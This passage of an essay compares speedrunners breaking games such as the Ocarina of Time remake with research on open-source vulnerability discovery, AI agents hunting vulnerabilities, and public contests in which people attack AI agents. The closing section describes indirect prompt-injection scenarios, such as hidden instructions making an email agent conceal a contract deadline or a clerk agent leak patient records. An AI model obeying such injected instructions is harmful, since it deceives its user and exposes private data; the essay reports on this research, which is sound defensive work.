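All of these methods require a copy of the target that the searcher can reset at will and that behaves like the original. eien86 found that changing how the game produced sound in his DOS emulator also changed its random events, so a run that worked with one setting could fail with another. If the copy is accurate, the searcher loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and nobody else needs to know about it. The developers of *Prince of Persia* could not see the 837 billion attempts, and could learn of the skips only when players published them. People who fuzz open-source software, and the AI agents that now look for vulnerabilities in it, can work just as privately. Outsiders who attack a chat model on its developer's servers cannot, because they have no copy of their own and the developer can record every attempt.

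## Why developers are caught out, and what patches do

Most developers learn of an exploit from a video, as everyone else does. Commentators then tend to say that players broke the game faster than its developers expected. That statement combines three claims: players find more faults than developers do, they find them sooner, and the developers misjudged the players.

It is hard to check whether players find more faults than testers do, because studios rarely publish their lists of known bugs. If a finished game has a glitch, the testers may have missed it, or they may have reported it and a manager decided to leave it in. Whether players find faults sooner depends on whether we count days or hours of play. A studio has its game for years and players may need only days to find a fault, but a popular game's players can put in more hours in those days than the studio's testers did in a year.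 The best evidence of misjudgement would be the developers' own account of what they expected, ideally from before the release. Nintendo gave a partial account in November 2026.

### The *Ocarina of Time* remake

Nintendo released its remake of *Ocarina of Time* for the Switch 2 on 5 November 2026, according to The News International's *Ocarina of Time remake gets first patch* (2026). In the 1998 original, the hero, Link, jumps automatically when he runs off certain ledges, but in the remake the player can press a button to make him jump anywhere.

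Two days before the release, VGC's *Nintendo explains why Zelda* (2026) reported an interview in which the developers discussed this change. Eiji Aonuma, the series' producer, said the automatic jump had been convenient because it gave the developers more control over where players could go. Without it, they had to "anticipate all kinds of player behavior" and adjust the environment. They also had to make the gaps work for both child and adult Link, who jump different distances. GamingBolt, reporting the same interview, adds that the team rebuilt the game from scratch, comparing each feature with the original.

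So Nintendo knew the jump would create problems. But its developers were talking mainly about ordinary players, who might wander somewhere unfinished or fail to cross a gap. They didn't say how many exploits they expected or how soon.

Norman (2026) reports in *Speedrunners Didn't Take Long To Find New Ways To Break Ocarina* that players were looking for exploits within hours of the release. The next day, a runner called gymnast89 reached the credits in about four and a half hours. By 7 November, players had found that they could launch Link high into the air by having him look down and play his ocarina while standing on a magic bean plant or inside an open chest. Norman thinks a runner called ZFG was the first to find the bean plant version. Another glitch let Link stay in the air while the player switched between items.

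Knowledge of earlier *Zelda* games helped runners look for glitches in the remake. Kotzer (2026), in *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways*, reports that the hookshot jump, a trick from the original that uses Link's grappling hook to get over buildings, appeared to work in the remake. This is surprising because the remake has new code. Perhaps the developers matched the feel of the original so closely that they recreated the conditions for the trick. Runners also began testing the menus and the inventory, which had produced glitches in earlier games.

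Other glitches depended on new features. Link can now step into an open chest, and one version of the launch begins there. The new jump button also led to a glitch called Jump Slash Cancel, which gives Link endless jumps and lets him leave the map.

By 8 November, the players could finish the Shadow Temple, normally a dungeon for adult Link, while he was still a child. The game then turned him into an adult automatically, which could save a lot of time. But Kotzer quotes a player who said that one obstacle still kept them from using this in a speedrun.

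None of this shows that the developers were surprised, though Norman was. He had expected players to break the game quickly, but the number of glitches they found so early still impressed him. Some of the developers may also have known less about the original than the runners did. According to GamesRadar+'s *Not all Zelda*, Aonuma said that not everyone on the team had played it, and a developer who hadn't would have less reason to try a hookshot jump.

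### Two updates within a week

On 26 November, three weeks after the release, Nintendo issued version 1.1.2. The notes described one fix, for a quest called "Malon's Friend" that some players could not complete. The bug was serious because it stopped players from learning the song that calls Link's horse. My Nintendo News' *Zelda* (2026) reported that the update also fixed other, unspecified issues.

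*Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026), from the fan site Gaming Reinvented, lists five glitches that stopped working after the unspecified fixes. Two more worked until version 1.1.3, which Nintendo released on 1 December.

| Glitch | What it did | Update that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump Slash Cancel | Gave Link endless jumps and let him leave the map | 1.1.2 |
| Actor Jump | Launched Link from a chest or a bean plant | 1.1.2 |
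| Infinite Hover Boots | Kept Link in the air if he used a bottle | 1.1.2 |
| T-pose trick | Got Link past blocks that normally require a song | 1.1.2 |
| Yiga Warp | Sent Link to the wrong place when the player reloaded an autosave late in the game | 1.1.2 |
| Minigame Escape | Let Link walk out of a minigame before it ended | 1.1.3 |
| Bottle Out of Bounds | Pushed Link outside the map, which could skip about 90% of the Shadow Temple | 1.1.3 |

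After the first update, runners could no longer enter the Shadow Temple early or collect certain important items ahead of time. Nobody using the new version could match any existing record. The site later wrote that the update had removed "a good 80%" of the tricks runners relied on, which sounds like an impression rather than a count.

The two surviving glitches were linked. The player escaped from the minigame by speaking to the shopkeeper from the very edge of the area where he responds. This let the player leave early from another scene, in which a potion seller asks Link to catch an escaped bug. The player could then use a different bug to summon the potion seller somewhere else, and his arrival pushed Link out of bounds. Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026) calls this the community's biggest discovery in years.

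The notes for version 1.1.3 mention only a fault in recording time trial results. According to Gaming Reinvented, Nintendo also shrank the area in which the shopkeeper responds, which stopped both glitches. The site complains that no other news outlet checked what the updates changed, so the list of fixes comes from a single source that openly dislikes them. Nintendo hasn't explained the fixes. Some glitches may have stopped working as a side effect of other changes, though it is unlikely that all seven did.

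The runners had made Nintendo's work easier by publishing explanations of at least three of the first five glitches on a public site, so the programmers did not need to work out how to reproduce them. The launch glitch lasted 19 days after the first clips appeared. Developers who are still updating a game can use published techniques as bug reports.

### Fixing the trigger or the fault

A patch can remove a fault or just one way of triggering it. Nintendo could have prevented the *Lost Levels* crash by rearranging the enemies in the final level, but the game would still have searched past the end of its list. Players later reached the same fault in the original *Super Mario Bros.* from a glitched area. If the programmers had made the search stop at the end of the list, neither way of triggering the fault would have worked.

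The change to the shopkeeper seems to remove a trigger. Gaming Reinvented says that it fixed the glitch at its source, since Bottle Out of Bounds depended on Minigame Escape. But shrinking the shopkeeper's area would not alone stop the potion seller from appearing in the wrong place. If that fault remains, anyone who finds another way out of his scene may be able to use it again. Players took three years to find the missing step in the *Wind Waker* barrier skip, so a few days without a new exploit after an update are little evidence that the fault is gone. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it trains a model to refuse one reported jailbreak.

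Developers can end up patching the same kind of exploit repeatedly, as Nintendo did with *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom*, released on 12 May 2023. Players soon found several ways to duplicate items, which gave them an almost unlimited supply of valuable materials. Version 1.1.2 removed the most popular methods in late May. Players found others that worked in the new version, and version 1.2.0 removed some of those in early July. Each update removed particular methods, but players were happy to use any method that worked. To stop duplication altogether, the programmers would have had to find every situation in which the game could fail to track an item correctly.

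Removing the fault itself is more thorough, but it can be riskier, because other parts of the program may depend on the code that changes. The developers of an earlier *Ocarina of Time* remake, for the handheld Nintendo 3DS in 2011, ran into this problem. In Nintendo's *The Idealized Borderline*, they explain that the original checked for collisions between Link and monsters 20 times a second. They raised this to 30 and tried to keep the difficulty the same, but a colleague who didn't know about the change noticed that the game felt harder. The programmers were also dismayed to find numbers in the old code that allowed for the original console's slowness. Although these changes were made for a remake, a patch can break a hidden assumption in the same way and create a new fault.

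A patch also has no effect on copies that never receive it. Gaming Reinvented advised speedrunners to put off updating the *Ocarina of Time* remake, even though they would lose some features of Zelda Notes, a companion service that requires the latest version. A community can keep separate records for different versions, or let runners choose the fastest version.

*Elden Ring*, which FromSoftware released on 25 February 2022, shows how far records can fall while a studio is still updating its game. A runner called Distortion2 finished it in under half an hour in March and in under seven minutes in April. FromSoftware released version 1.03 on 17 March and version 1.04 on 19 April. When an update removes a technique, runners on a PC can often go back to an older version, so a fix that reaches new players may not stop the people who use the technique most.

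Before consoles went online, a developer could fix a game only by selling a new version. In *Metroid Prime*, released for Nintendo's GameCube in 2002, players learned to collect the Space Jump Boots, which allow a second jump in mid-air, much earlier than the designers had planned. Later versions, including the European release and a 2009 collection for the Wii, closed some of the known shortcuts. The shortcuts still worked on the first American discs, which the developer could not change, so runners looked for those.

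### Why developers leave glitches in

Studios have good reasons to leave some faults unfixed, especially just before a release. Suppose a studio has a month left and knows of a bug that will prevent one player in a thousand from finishing a quest. If two million people buy the game, 2,000 will get stuck. The studio also knows of 100 glitches that only an expert could perform and that harm nobody. If each fix has a 2% chance of breaking something else, fixing all 100 would create about two new faults, either of which might affect ordinary players. The studio should fix the quest and probably leave most of the glitches alone.

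Gaming Reinvented makes a similar case against Nintendo's updates. It argues that tricks such as Jump Slash Cancel are too finicky to do by accident, so removing them only spoils the fun for people who enjoy them. But it concedes that a careless player could set off the Yiga Warp, and that an unlucky one might set off the Actor Jump. It also mentions that Jump Slash Cancel had been going viral on social media. A video can teach a trick to many ordinary players who would never have discovered it by accident, and some of them may then get stuck where the game can't continue. That may be why Nintendo removed Jump Slash Cancel, though the company hasn't said so.

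The team behind the 2011 remake made the opposite choice. Its programmers wanted to remove the old bugs, but colleagues who had played the original said the bugs were fun. Moriya, one of the developers, told Nintendo's president, Satoru Iwata, that the team left bugs in "if they didn't cause any trouble and were beneficial". They reluctantly fixed the ones they could not allow. Iwata remarked that they had treated the bugs like features and gone out of their way to preserve them.

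Strictly speaking, a bug that developers recreate on purpose is no longer a glitch. Players can't tell from the screen which oddities are intended, so anyone who counted those in the 2011 version as evidence of poor testing would have included some that the developers had worked to keep.

Developers do sometimes misjudge players, and the same team admitted it. Mario Club, Nintendo's in-house testing group, tried the 2011 version before its release. Most of the testers had never played the original, and Nintendo's *One Mistake is Too Many* records that many of them got stuck "at places we had never imagined they would". This is the clearest admission of surprise from any of the *Zelda* developers, but it is about difficulty, not exploits. Newcomers can show a developer where a hint is missing because they don't know where to go, but they are unlikely to try a trick that took experienced runners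 years to learn.

### Quick finds and slow ones

Many of the players who worked so quickly on the remake have studied the original game for decades, yet they took 27 years to find a way past most of the Fire Temple, one of its main dungeons. As GamesRadar+ explains, Link has to be about to die when a timer runs out. He uses a hookshot jump to fly towards the top of the temple, and by the time he dies he is on another floor, where a fairy revives him. The skip saves two minutes, and runners had considered it one of the biggest tricks still left to find. In 2026, 28 years after the game's release, players found another glitch, which changes two major boss fights, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda*.

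A crowd that finds some faults in three days can miss others for a quarter of a century. Players find common faults first, and a new game still has all of them, so the rate of discovery in the first week after release overstates how quickly players will find the rest.

The choice of games also exaggerates how fast players find exploits. *Ocarina of Time* has had a large and skilled speedrunning community for many years, and those players already partly understood the remake when it came out. *Elden Ring* and *Tears of the Kingdom* were among the most popular games of their years. Journalists write about games that players break in a weekend, rather than games that nobody breaks or tries to break. To find out how fast players usually are, researchers would have to record how long players spent on every game released in a given year, including the obscure ones, before the first exploit appeared.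 They would also need the studios' private bug lists to know which of those exploits surprised the developers.

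## What studies of open-source vulnerability discovery found

Open-source projects publish their code and version history, which game studios keep private. The history records who changed each line and when, so researchers can work out roughly when a fault entered a program and how long it stayed there. Several teams have used these records to test the popular belief that a large enough crowd soon finds every fault.

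### Raymond's law

The programmer Eric Raymond turned this belief into a slogan in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. In its longer form, the law is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly identify almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds the problem is usually not the person who sees the fix, and that finding the problem is harder.

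Raymond's reasoning resembles the case for variety among glitch hunters, since a bug that baffles most people may be easy for someone else. Bug hunters also need little coordination, so adding more of them doesn't slow the work. His evidence was weaker. He argued that Linux would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs if the law were false, but a system can run for years with faults that never disturb its users.

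The slogan also leaves out some conditions. Raymond was writing about people who use a program, care enough to investigate its problems, and constantly receive new versions to test, and publishing source code doesn't ensure that such people will examine it. In the early 1990s, Torvalds sometimes released more than one version of the kernel in a day.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. It lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message, which the other computer sends back. The sender also states the message's length, and for two years OpenSSL did not verify it. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the other computer's memory. *The Lost Levels* has a similar fault, since it searches past the end of a list, but the OpenSSL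 fault could reveal passwords and the private keys that protect a site's traffic.

According to Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, an unpaid volunteer introduced the Heartbleed bug into the encryption library OpenSSL in 2011, and a second person approved the change. The bug reached the public in a version released in March 2012. Thousands of large companies used the library for free, and none of them noticed the bug. Someone at Google found it around 21 March 2014, and OpenSSL announced it on 7 April. By then it affected an estimated 24% to 55% of popular websites that used HTTPS.

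Hundreds of millions of people used OpenSSL without knowing it, but they could not have found Heartbleed by accident. Normal software always sends the correct message length, so the bug never caused a crash or an odd result in ordinary use. Players can find a game glitch by running into a wall, but someone had to look for Heartbleed, either by reading the code or by deliberately sending messages with a false length.

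Few people had time to look for bugs in OpenSSL. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* reported that the project had 11 developers, one of them full-time, and had received $2,000 in donations over the previous year. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told Communications of the ACM that he still believed the saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but stressed the word "enough". He said visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to read it.

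After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund that paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, counted 66 reported vulnerabilities in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. The rate rose from about four a year to about twenty. The earlier rate is closer to six a year if counted from 2002, when OpenSSL began listing vulnerabilities.

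The new developers also changed a lot of code and may have introduced some of the 110 vulnerabilities themselves. But at least 37 of the 110 affected version 0.9.8, which first came out in 2005, nine years before Heartbleed became public. That version had 103 vulnerabilities in total, and at most 66 of them could have been among the earlier reports. Before 2014, OpenSSL's list of known vulnerabilities was short mainly because few people were searching. Walden concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is a poor measure of a project's security.

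### Does the supply run out?

If people are using up a program's vulnerabilities, they should find new ones less often over time. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for this decline but could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant for long periods. Only one of the four operating systems he examined showed a decline, and he could think of other explanations for it. He argued that if years of hunting don't make a program noticeably safer, it is unclear what the effort achieves.

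Ozment and Schechter disagreed in *Milk or Wine*. They thought Rescorla's data was unsuitable because the database he used did not reliably record when a vulnerability first appeared. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and traced 140 vulnerabilities by hand through seven and a half years of its source code. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first version they studied, released in May 1998. Code from that version also made up 61% of the last version in the study, so the old code was no worse than the new.

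People reported 58 of these old vulnerabilities in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted the data acceptably. According to that model, the typical gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. The model's total number of finds grows as the logarithm of time, much as it does under the 1/t law for rare faults. By the model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the period, but this is only a rough guide because a logarithm has no upper limit.

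The decline was slow, even for such a careful project. Of the old vulnerabilities that were found, half took at least 2.6 years to find, counting from the start of the study. The vulnerabilities were older than this count suggests, because programmers had written the code before the study began.

Ozment and Schechter did not know how many people were searching or how hard, and they acknowledge that reports also become rarer when people lose interest. They sometimes had to count several related faults as one, which may have exaggerated the decline in reports. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became more secure with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. A temporary loss of interest is less likely to explain a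 trend that lasts two decades.

### How long vulnerabilities live

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, measured how long vulnerabilities stay in programs that are still changing. It covered 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects. For 1,171 of them, other people had already traced the change that introduced the fault. For most of the rest, the team estimated when the fault was introduced from the history of the code that programmers changed to fix it. A single estimate can easily be wrong by two years or more, but the errors largely cancel out when many estimates are averaged.

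| Project | What it is | Average lifetime (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | The code behind Google's Chrome browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | A browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux | An operating system kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | An encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | A programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | A tool for inspecting network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |
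| All vulnerabilities in the study | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Raymond used Linux as his main example, but an average of 4.7 years is hard to reconcile with his claim that people find problems quickly. The claim may be more accurate for ordinary bugs. Qu (2026) analysed 125,000 Linux kernel bugs and found that they stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the difference is what one would expect if users notice bugs that get in their way and overlook those that only an attacker would trigger.

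Chromium's short vulnerability lifetimes may partly reflect its fairly young code, since a fault can't be older than the code that contains it. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the age of a project's vulnerabilities rises and falls with the age of its code in general. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to people searching harder, helped by Google's money, security staff and bug bounty.

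The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that somebody will fix a vulnerability within the next year is about 22%, whether it is a week old or ten years old. The study includes only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found and fixed. The hardest ones to find may still be in the code, where no study of this kind can count them. Their absence may explain why the result seems to contradict the arithmetic of rare faults, in which the faults that survive are the hardest to find.

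The vulnerabilities that programmers fix are also getting older, by about 43 days a year on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues think programmers are probably introducing new vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fix old ones. The average age would also rise if programmers were adding few new vulnerabilities and working through an old stock, but the lifetimes should then gradually stop following an exponential distribution, and they haven't.

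That is compatible with the decline in OpenBSD, because Ozment and Schechter followed a fixed set of old vulnerabilities while Alexopoulos and colleagues looked at whole projects. Old code can become safer each year while programmers keep adding new code with new faults. Nobody adds code to a game cartridge, so the number of faults left for players to find can only fall.

### Files with many authors

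Linux's developers both look for faults and create them. Meneely tested which effect is stronger in his 2011 doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*. He counted how many people had changed each of 10,454 Linux kernel files in the 16 months before a release, then checked which files turned out to contain a vulnerability over the next five years.

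The vulnerable files had more developers than the other files, an average of 5.0 against 2.2, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more eyeballs made code safer. Among files that at least nine people had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with less than 3% of the rest. Meneely found the same tendency in PHP and Wireshark. Files were also more likely to be vulnerable if groups of developers who otherwise worked apart had all worked on them.

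The 44.4% is less dramatic than it looks, because only about 60 files had nine or more developers, and they accounted for fewer than a tenth of the vulnerable files. Some files also attract more developers because they are larger or more important. Vulnerable files had been changed 14.2 times on average, compared with 4.0 for the others, and each change can introduce a mistake, whoever makes it.

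Raymond's law could explain part of the pattern. Meneely could count a file as vulnerable only if somebody had found a vulnerability in it, and people probably look harder at the busiest files. Some of the files he calls neutral may have had vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed.

Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, looked at reviewing separately from writing code by counting only the people who reviewed each change to Chromium before it went in. Files with more reviewers were still more likely to be vulnerable, although reviewers with security experience helped. Perhaps developers ask more people to review a change when it is difficult. Outsiders who only search, such as glitch hunters playing *Super Mario 64*, can't add faults to the code, so none of this is evidence against having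 large crowds of them search.

### What outsiders find in browsers

Bug bounties attract people who search a program without writing any of it, so they resemble glitch hunters more than Linux's developers do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25,358 valid security reports about Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 about Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders sent in 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

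Insiders and outsiders found different kinds of faults. In Chromium, insiders most often found code that reads or writes beyond the limits of a piece of memory, while outsiders most often found code that uses memory after the program has released it. In Firefox, insiders reported the most faults in the part that speeds up JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, while outsiders reported the most in the part that handles a page's structure. Outsiders also concentrated on the stable releases that ordinary people use, which accounted for 79% of their Chromium reports, compared with 50% for insiders.

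Atefi and colleagues conclude that the outsiders complement the companies' own teams. They are probably right, but the fact that the two groups found different mixes of faults doesn't prove that the insiders would have missed what the outsiders found. The insiders may have had other priorities. Their reports also include faults that the companies' automated tools found, which may explain some of the difference.

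Companies mainly want to know about the vulnerabilities that attackers will exploit, but bounty hunters don't always look where attackers do. The researchers identified 37 Chromium vulnerabilities and 18 Firefox ones that attackers had exploited. The Firefox ones were most often in the XPConnect component, which seldom appeared in outsiders' reports, though with so few cases this mismatch could be due to chance. In Chromium, however, all 37 affected stable releases, where outsiders already did most of their searching.

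### How often two people find the same fault

A company gains little from fixing a vulnerability that no attacker would ever have found. Nobody can directly observe whether an attacker would have found it, so researchers measure rediscovery, which is how often people independently find a fault that someone else has already found. If honest searchers often find the same faults, attackers probably find them too.

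The two sides of Rescorla's dispute expect different rates of rediscovery. If a program contains an enormous number of vulnerabilities, hunting barely reduces the supply, and two people will seldom find the same one. Schneier conjectured instead that when one person finds a vulnerability, someone else probably soon will or recently has. Ozment found that 7.69% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's security bulletins had more than one independent finder. He concluded that rediscovery was too common to ignore, though the figure rests on only 14 cases.

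Atefi and colleagues worked with thousands of reports and counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two people had reported it.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

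In Chromium, people rediscovered twice as large a share of the vulnerabilities in stable releases as in development releases, the unfinished versions that mostly testers use. But the stable releases also had about six and a half times as many outside reporters, and their vulnerabilities stayed open about six and a half times as long. If the vulnerabilities in both were equally easy to find, the rediscovery rate should have far more than doubled. Atefi and colleagues infer that testers remove many of the easy ones during development. The Firefox data support this inference less clearly, because its stable releases had more reporters but their vulnerabilities were fixed sooner.

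Rediscoveries also come in clusters. A second report is most likely within a few days of the first, then the chance drops and stays low for a long time. Heartbleed is an extreme case. It apparently went unnoticed for two years before Google discovered it. The security company Codenomicon found it independently about two weeks later, two days after Google reported it. At a rate of one discovery in two years, the chance of another within two weeks would have been about 2%.

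The companies' payment rules gave hunters no reason to save up their finds until a stable release, a possibility Atefi and colleagues considered. Another possibility is that people find some faults soon after programmers introduce them, when the code is new to everybody. That can't explain Heartbleed, which was two years old when two teams found it. Perhaps both teams had begun using similar methods or become interested in the same kind of code.

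### Why the rates disagree

Before the browser study, most estimates of the rediscovery rate were between 1% and 9%, and Herr, Schneier and Morris then argued that the true rate was higher. Finifter and colleagues estimated a rate of 4.6% for Chromium, about half of what Atefi and colleagues later found for its stable releases.

Some of the disagreement is about what to count as the rediscovery rate, which could mean any of four figures from the same Chromium records. The records contain 18 duplicate reports for every 100 original ones, so duplicates make up 15% of all reports. The share of vulnerabilities that people found more than once is lower, at 4% or 9% depending on the release, partly because several people may report the same one.

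The rediscovery rate also depends on how long rediscoveries are counted. A fault with a 1% chance of rediscovery each month has a 3% chance over three months and an 11% chance over a year. Counting normally stops when the fault is fixed, so a company that fixes faults quickly will seem to have a low rate. This may be why Firefox's development releases, where a fix took 103 days on average, had almost three times the rate of Chromium's, where a fix took 12 days.

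The rediscovery rate also depends on which vulnerabilities are studied. Hundreds of skilled people search browsers for the same rewards, which raises the rate. An intelligence agency that keeps vulnerabilities secret for its own use would probably see a lower rate, because it has good reason to collect faults that others are unlikely to find. Neither rate applies to a small library whose code hardly anybody reads.

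A high rate of rediscovery favours fixing vulnerabilities quickly, because an attacker may already have found them or soon will. It also makes secrecy dangerous, since an agency that keeps a vulnerability secret leaves everyone exposed to anyone else who finds it. A low rate weakens both arguments. Some researchers have suggested against looking for vulnerabilities in advance, because a patch shows attackers where the fault was, and they can then exploit that fault against people who haven't updated.

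Even a low rate of rediscovery can be a problem for anyone who keeps many vulnerabilities secret. Suppose an agency holds 100 vulnerabilities and outsiders have a 5% chance of finding each one in any year. A single vulnerability will more likely than not stay secret for over a decade. But the agency should expect outsiders to find about five in the first year, and the chance that they find at least one is over 99%. The agency won't necessarily know which ones, because criminals don't report what they find.

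### When AI agents do the looking

All these rates come from a time when skilled people had to do most of the searching. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* attributes much of ordinary software's safety to the scarcity of such people. Experts would spend months learning how a browser handles fonts because a way into a browser is valuable, but they ignored the software in routers, printers and hospital systems, much of which had never been tested with a fuzzer. AI agents have made this kind of expert scrutiny much easier to get.

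The essay describes how Anthropic's red team used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, all of which the team validated. Nicholas Carlini, who works with the team, explained that he starts a separate run of the model from every source file in a project, then has the model check each resulting report in a new run. According to the essay, this process has a success rate of almost 100%. One target was Ghost, a popular program for running websites. The model found a serious fault in how Ghost handles its database.

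Starting each run from a different file varies the path it takes through the code, so the runs don't all lead to the same idea. But they all rely on one model's training, so they may miss the same faults. An experienced researcher quoted in the essay expects agents to find exploitable faults in almost everything, mainly by applying published methods. Many of the best human techniques have never been published, and he doubts that agents will easily work them out.

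Michał Zalewski, who wrote the widely used fuzzer AFL, is impressed by language models but expects less upheaval. In a June podcast, Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), he guessed that automated tools already found 80% or 90% of the faults fixed in browsers. He considers language models a fundamental improvement on those tools, but does not expect them to find an endless supply of vulnerabilities in well-made programs such as OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. He thinks the models find respectable numbers of new faults mostly in software that was already full of them.

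This fits the earlier findings on how long vulnerabilities last. A project such as Tcpdump, where the average vulnerability lasted almost nine years, probably has more old faults left than one where people have searched constantly. Agents can find those faults much faster than volunteers did, and the number of reports may fall again once they have. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the five years after Heartbleed, with four paid developers instead of thousands of agents.

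The people who maintain open-source projects have to deal with the results. According to the essay, they had already spent about 18 months complaining about a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Better models should make fewer false reports, but a valid report takes more work than a false one because somebody has to write, test and release a fix. If a project's volunteers could fix four vulnerabilities a month and agents reported ten, the project would have 72 known but unfixed vulnerabilities after a year. OpenSSL had almost 1,500 unanswered issues of all kinds in 2014, when people still wrote the reports by hand.

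Fuzzers caused the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Zalewski said the hard part of running them was getting the bugs fixed, because each maintainer wants a reproducible crash, reported the way their project prefers. He doesn't expect a language model to handle those conversations well. One of the podcast's hosts described a colleague who wanted to know how exposed their company's servers were to a certain kind of Linux bug. The colleague took some crashes from a fuzzer's public results and reproduced them right away. Nobody had established whether those crashes were dangerous.

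Agents are also likely to raise the rate of rediscovery. People who run the same model on the same code should find many of the same faults, whereas two human experts might have had different habits. If so, a vulnerability waiting in a maintainer's queue is more likely to be found by someone else than the old rediscovery rates of 4% to 12% suggest, and the vulnerabilities an agency keeps secret will be rediscovered sooner. Bounty programs would receive more duplicate reports, which they usually don't pay for, so outsiders would have less reason to take part.

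Defenders can use the same models, as Zalewski points out, and a company such as Google can search its browser for vulnerabilities before anyone else does and update it automatically. This is less help to a hospital whose networked equipment somebody has to visit and update by hand. Zalewski said that companies often run software that is five years out of date, and an attacker doesn't need to discover a new vulnerability to break into one of these companies.

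## Public competitions to break AI models: what was measured

Anyone can search OpenSSL for faults without permission, but outsiders usually need a developer's consent to attack a model thousands of times on the developer's servers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has that consent for its public contests, in which people compete for cash by making models break their rules.

Two of these contests have detailed published results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent challenge that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week injection competition, apparently held in late 2025. Both contests targeted agents,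 which are models that can act through tools such as a calendar or a command line.

| | Agent challenge | Injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44, in four weekly waves | 41, including 4 in a pilot wave |
| Attempts | 1,797,957 | 271,588 |
| Successes | 62,137 | 8,648 |
| Attack success rate | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

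The totals for the agent challenge are sums of the counts Gray Swan (2025) published for each model. Prizes averaged about $3 per success in the challenge and $5 in the competition.

In the agent challenge, participants could attack an agent in conversation or hide instructions in something it read. One task was to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. The injection competition allowed only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also took the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. For example, an email assistant had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

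### What counted as a success

Both contests relied mainly on automatic judges. In the agent challenge, either a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, three language models read the conversation and voted, or both methods were used. Participants who thought the judges were wrong could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and then to a person at the AI Security Institute.

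Participants had reason to appeal only against rejections, so errors in their favour were more likely to stay in the count. Zou, Lin and colleagues examined some of the successes by hand and found several that satisfied the wording of the rules but not their purpose. One agent was counted as having broken a ban on writing French because it had repeated a single word many times. In effect, the participants had found exploits in the contest as well as in the models. The published papers don't give the share of the 62,137 successes that were of this kind.

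In 32 of the injection competition's 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, such as whether the reply concealed what had happened. The reply had to score above 7. The organisers chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

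The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the injection competition could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The organisers divide successes by all attempts, which gives a rate of 3.2%; dividing by submissions instead gives 12.8%.

Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by computing a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each attack's text. If two attacks on the same model in the same scenario had the same hash, they kept one. An attack with one comma changed has a different hash and counts as new, so the 8,648 successes include many near-copies. Zou, Lin and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates from the totals of the agent challenge. Unlike the count of 237 Mario glitches, these totals are not counts of distinct faults.

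### Rates by model

Every model in both contests failed at least some of the time. In the agent challenge, participants broke every model in every scenario, but some models took many more attempts than others.

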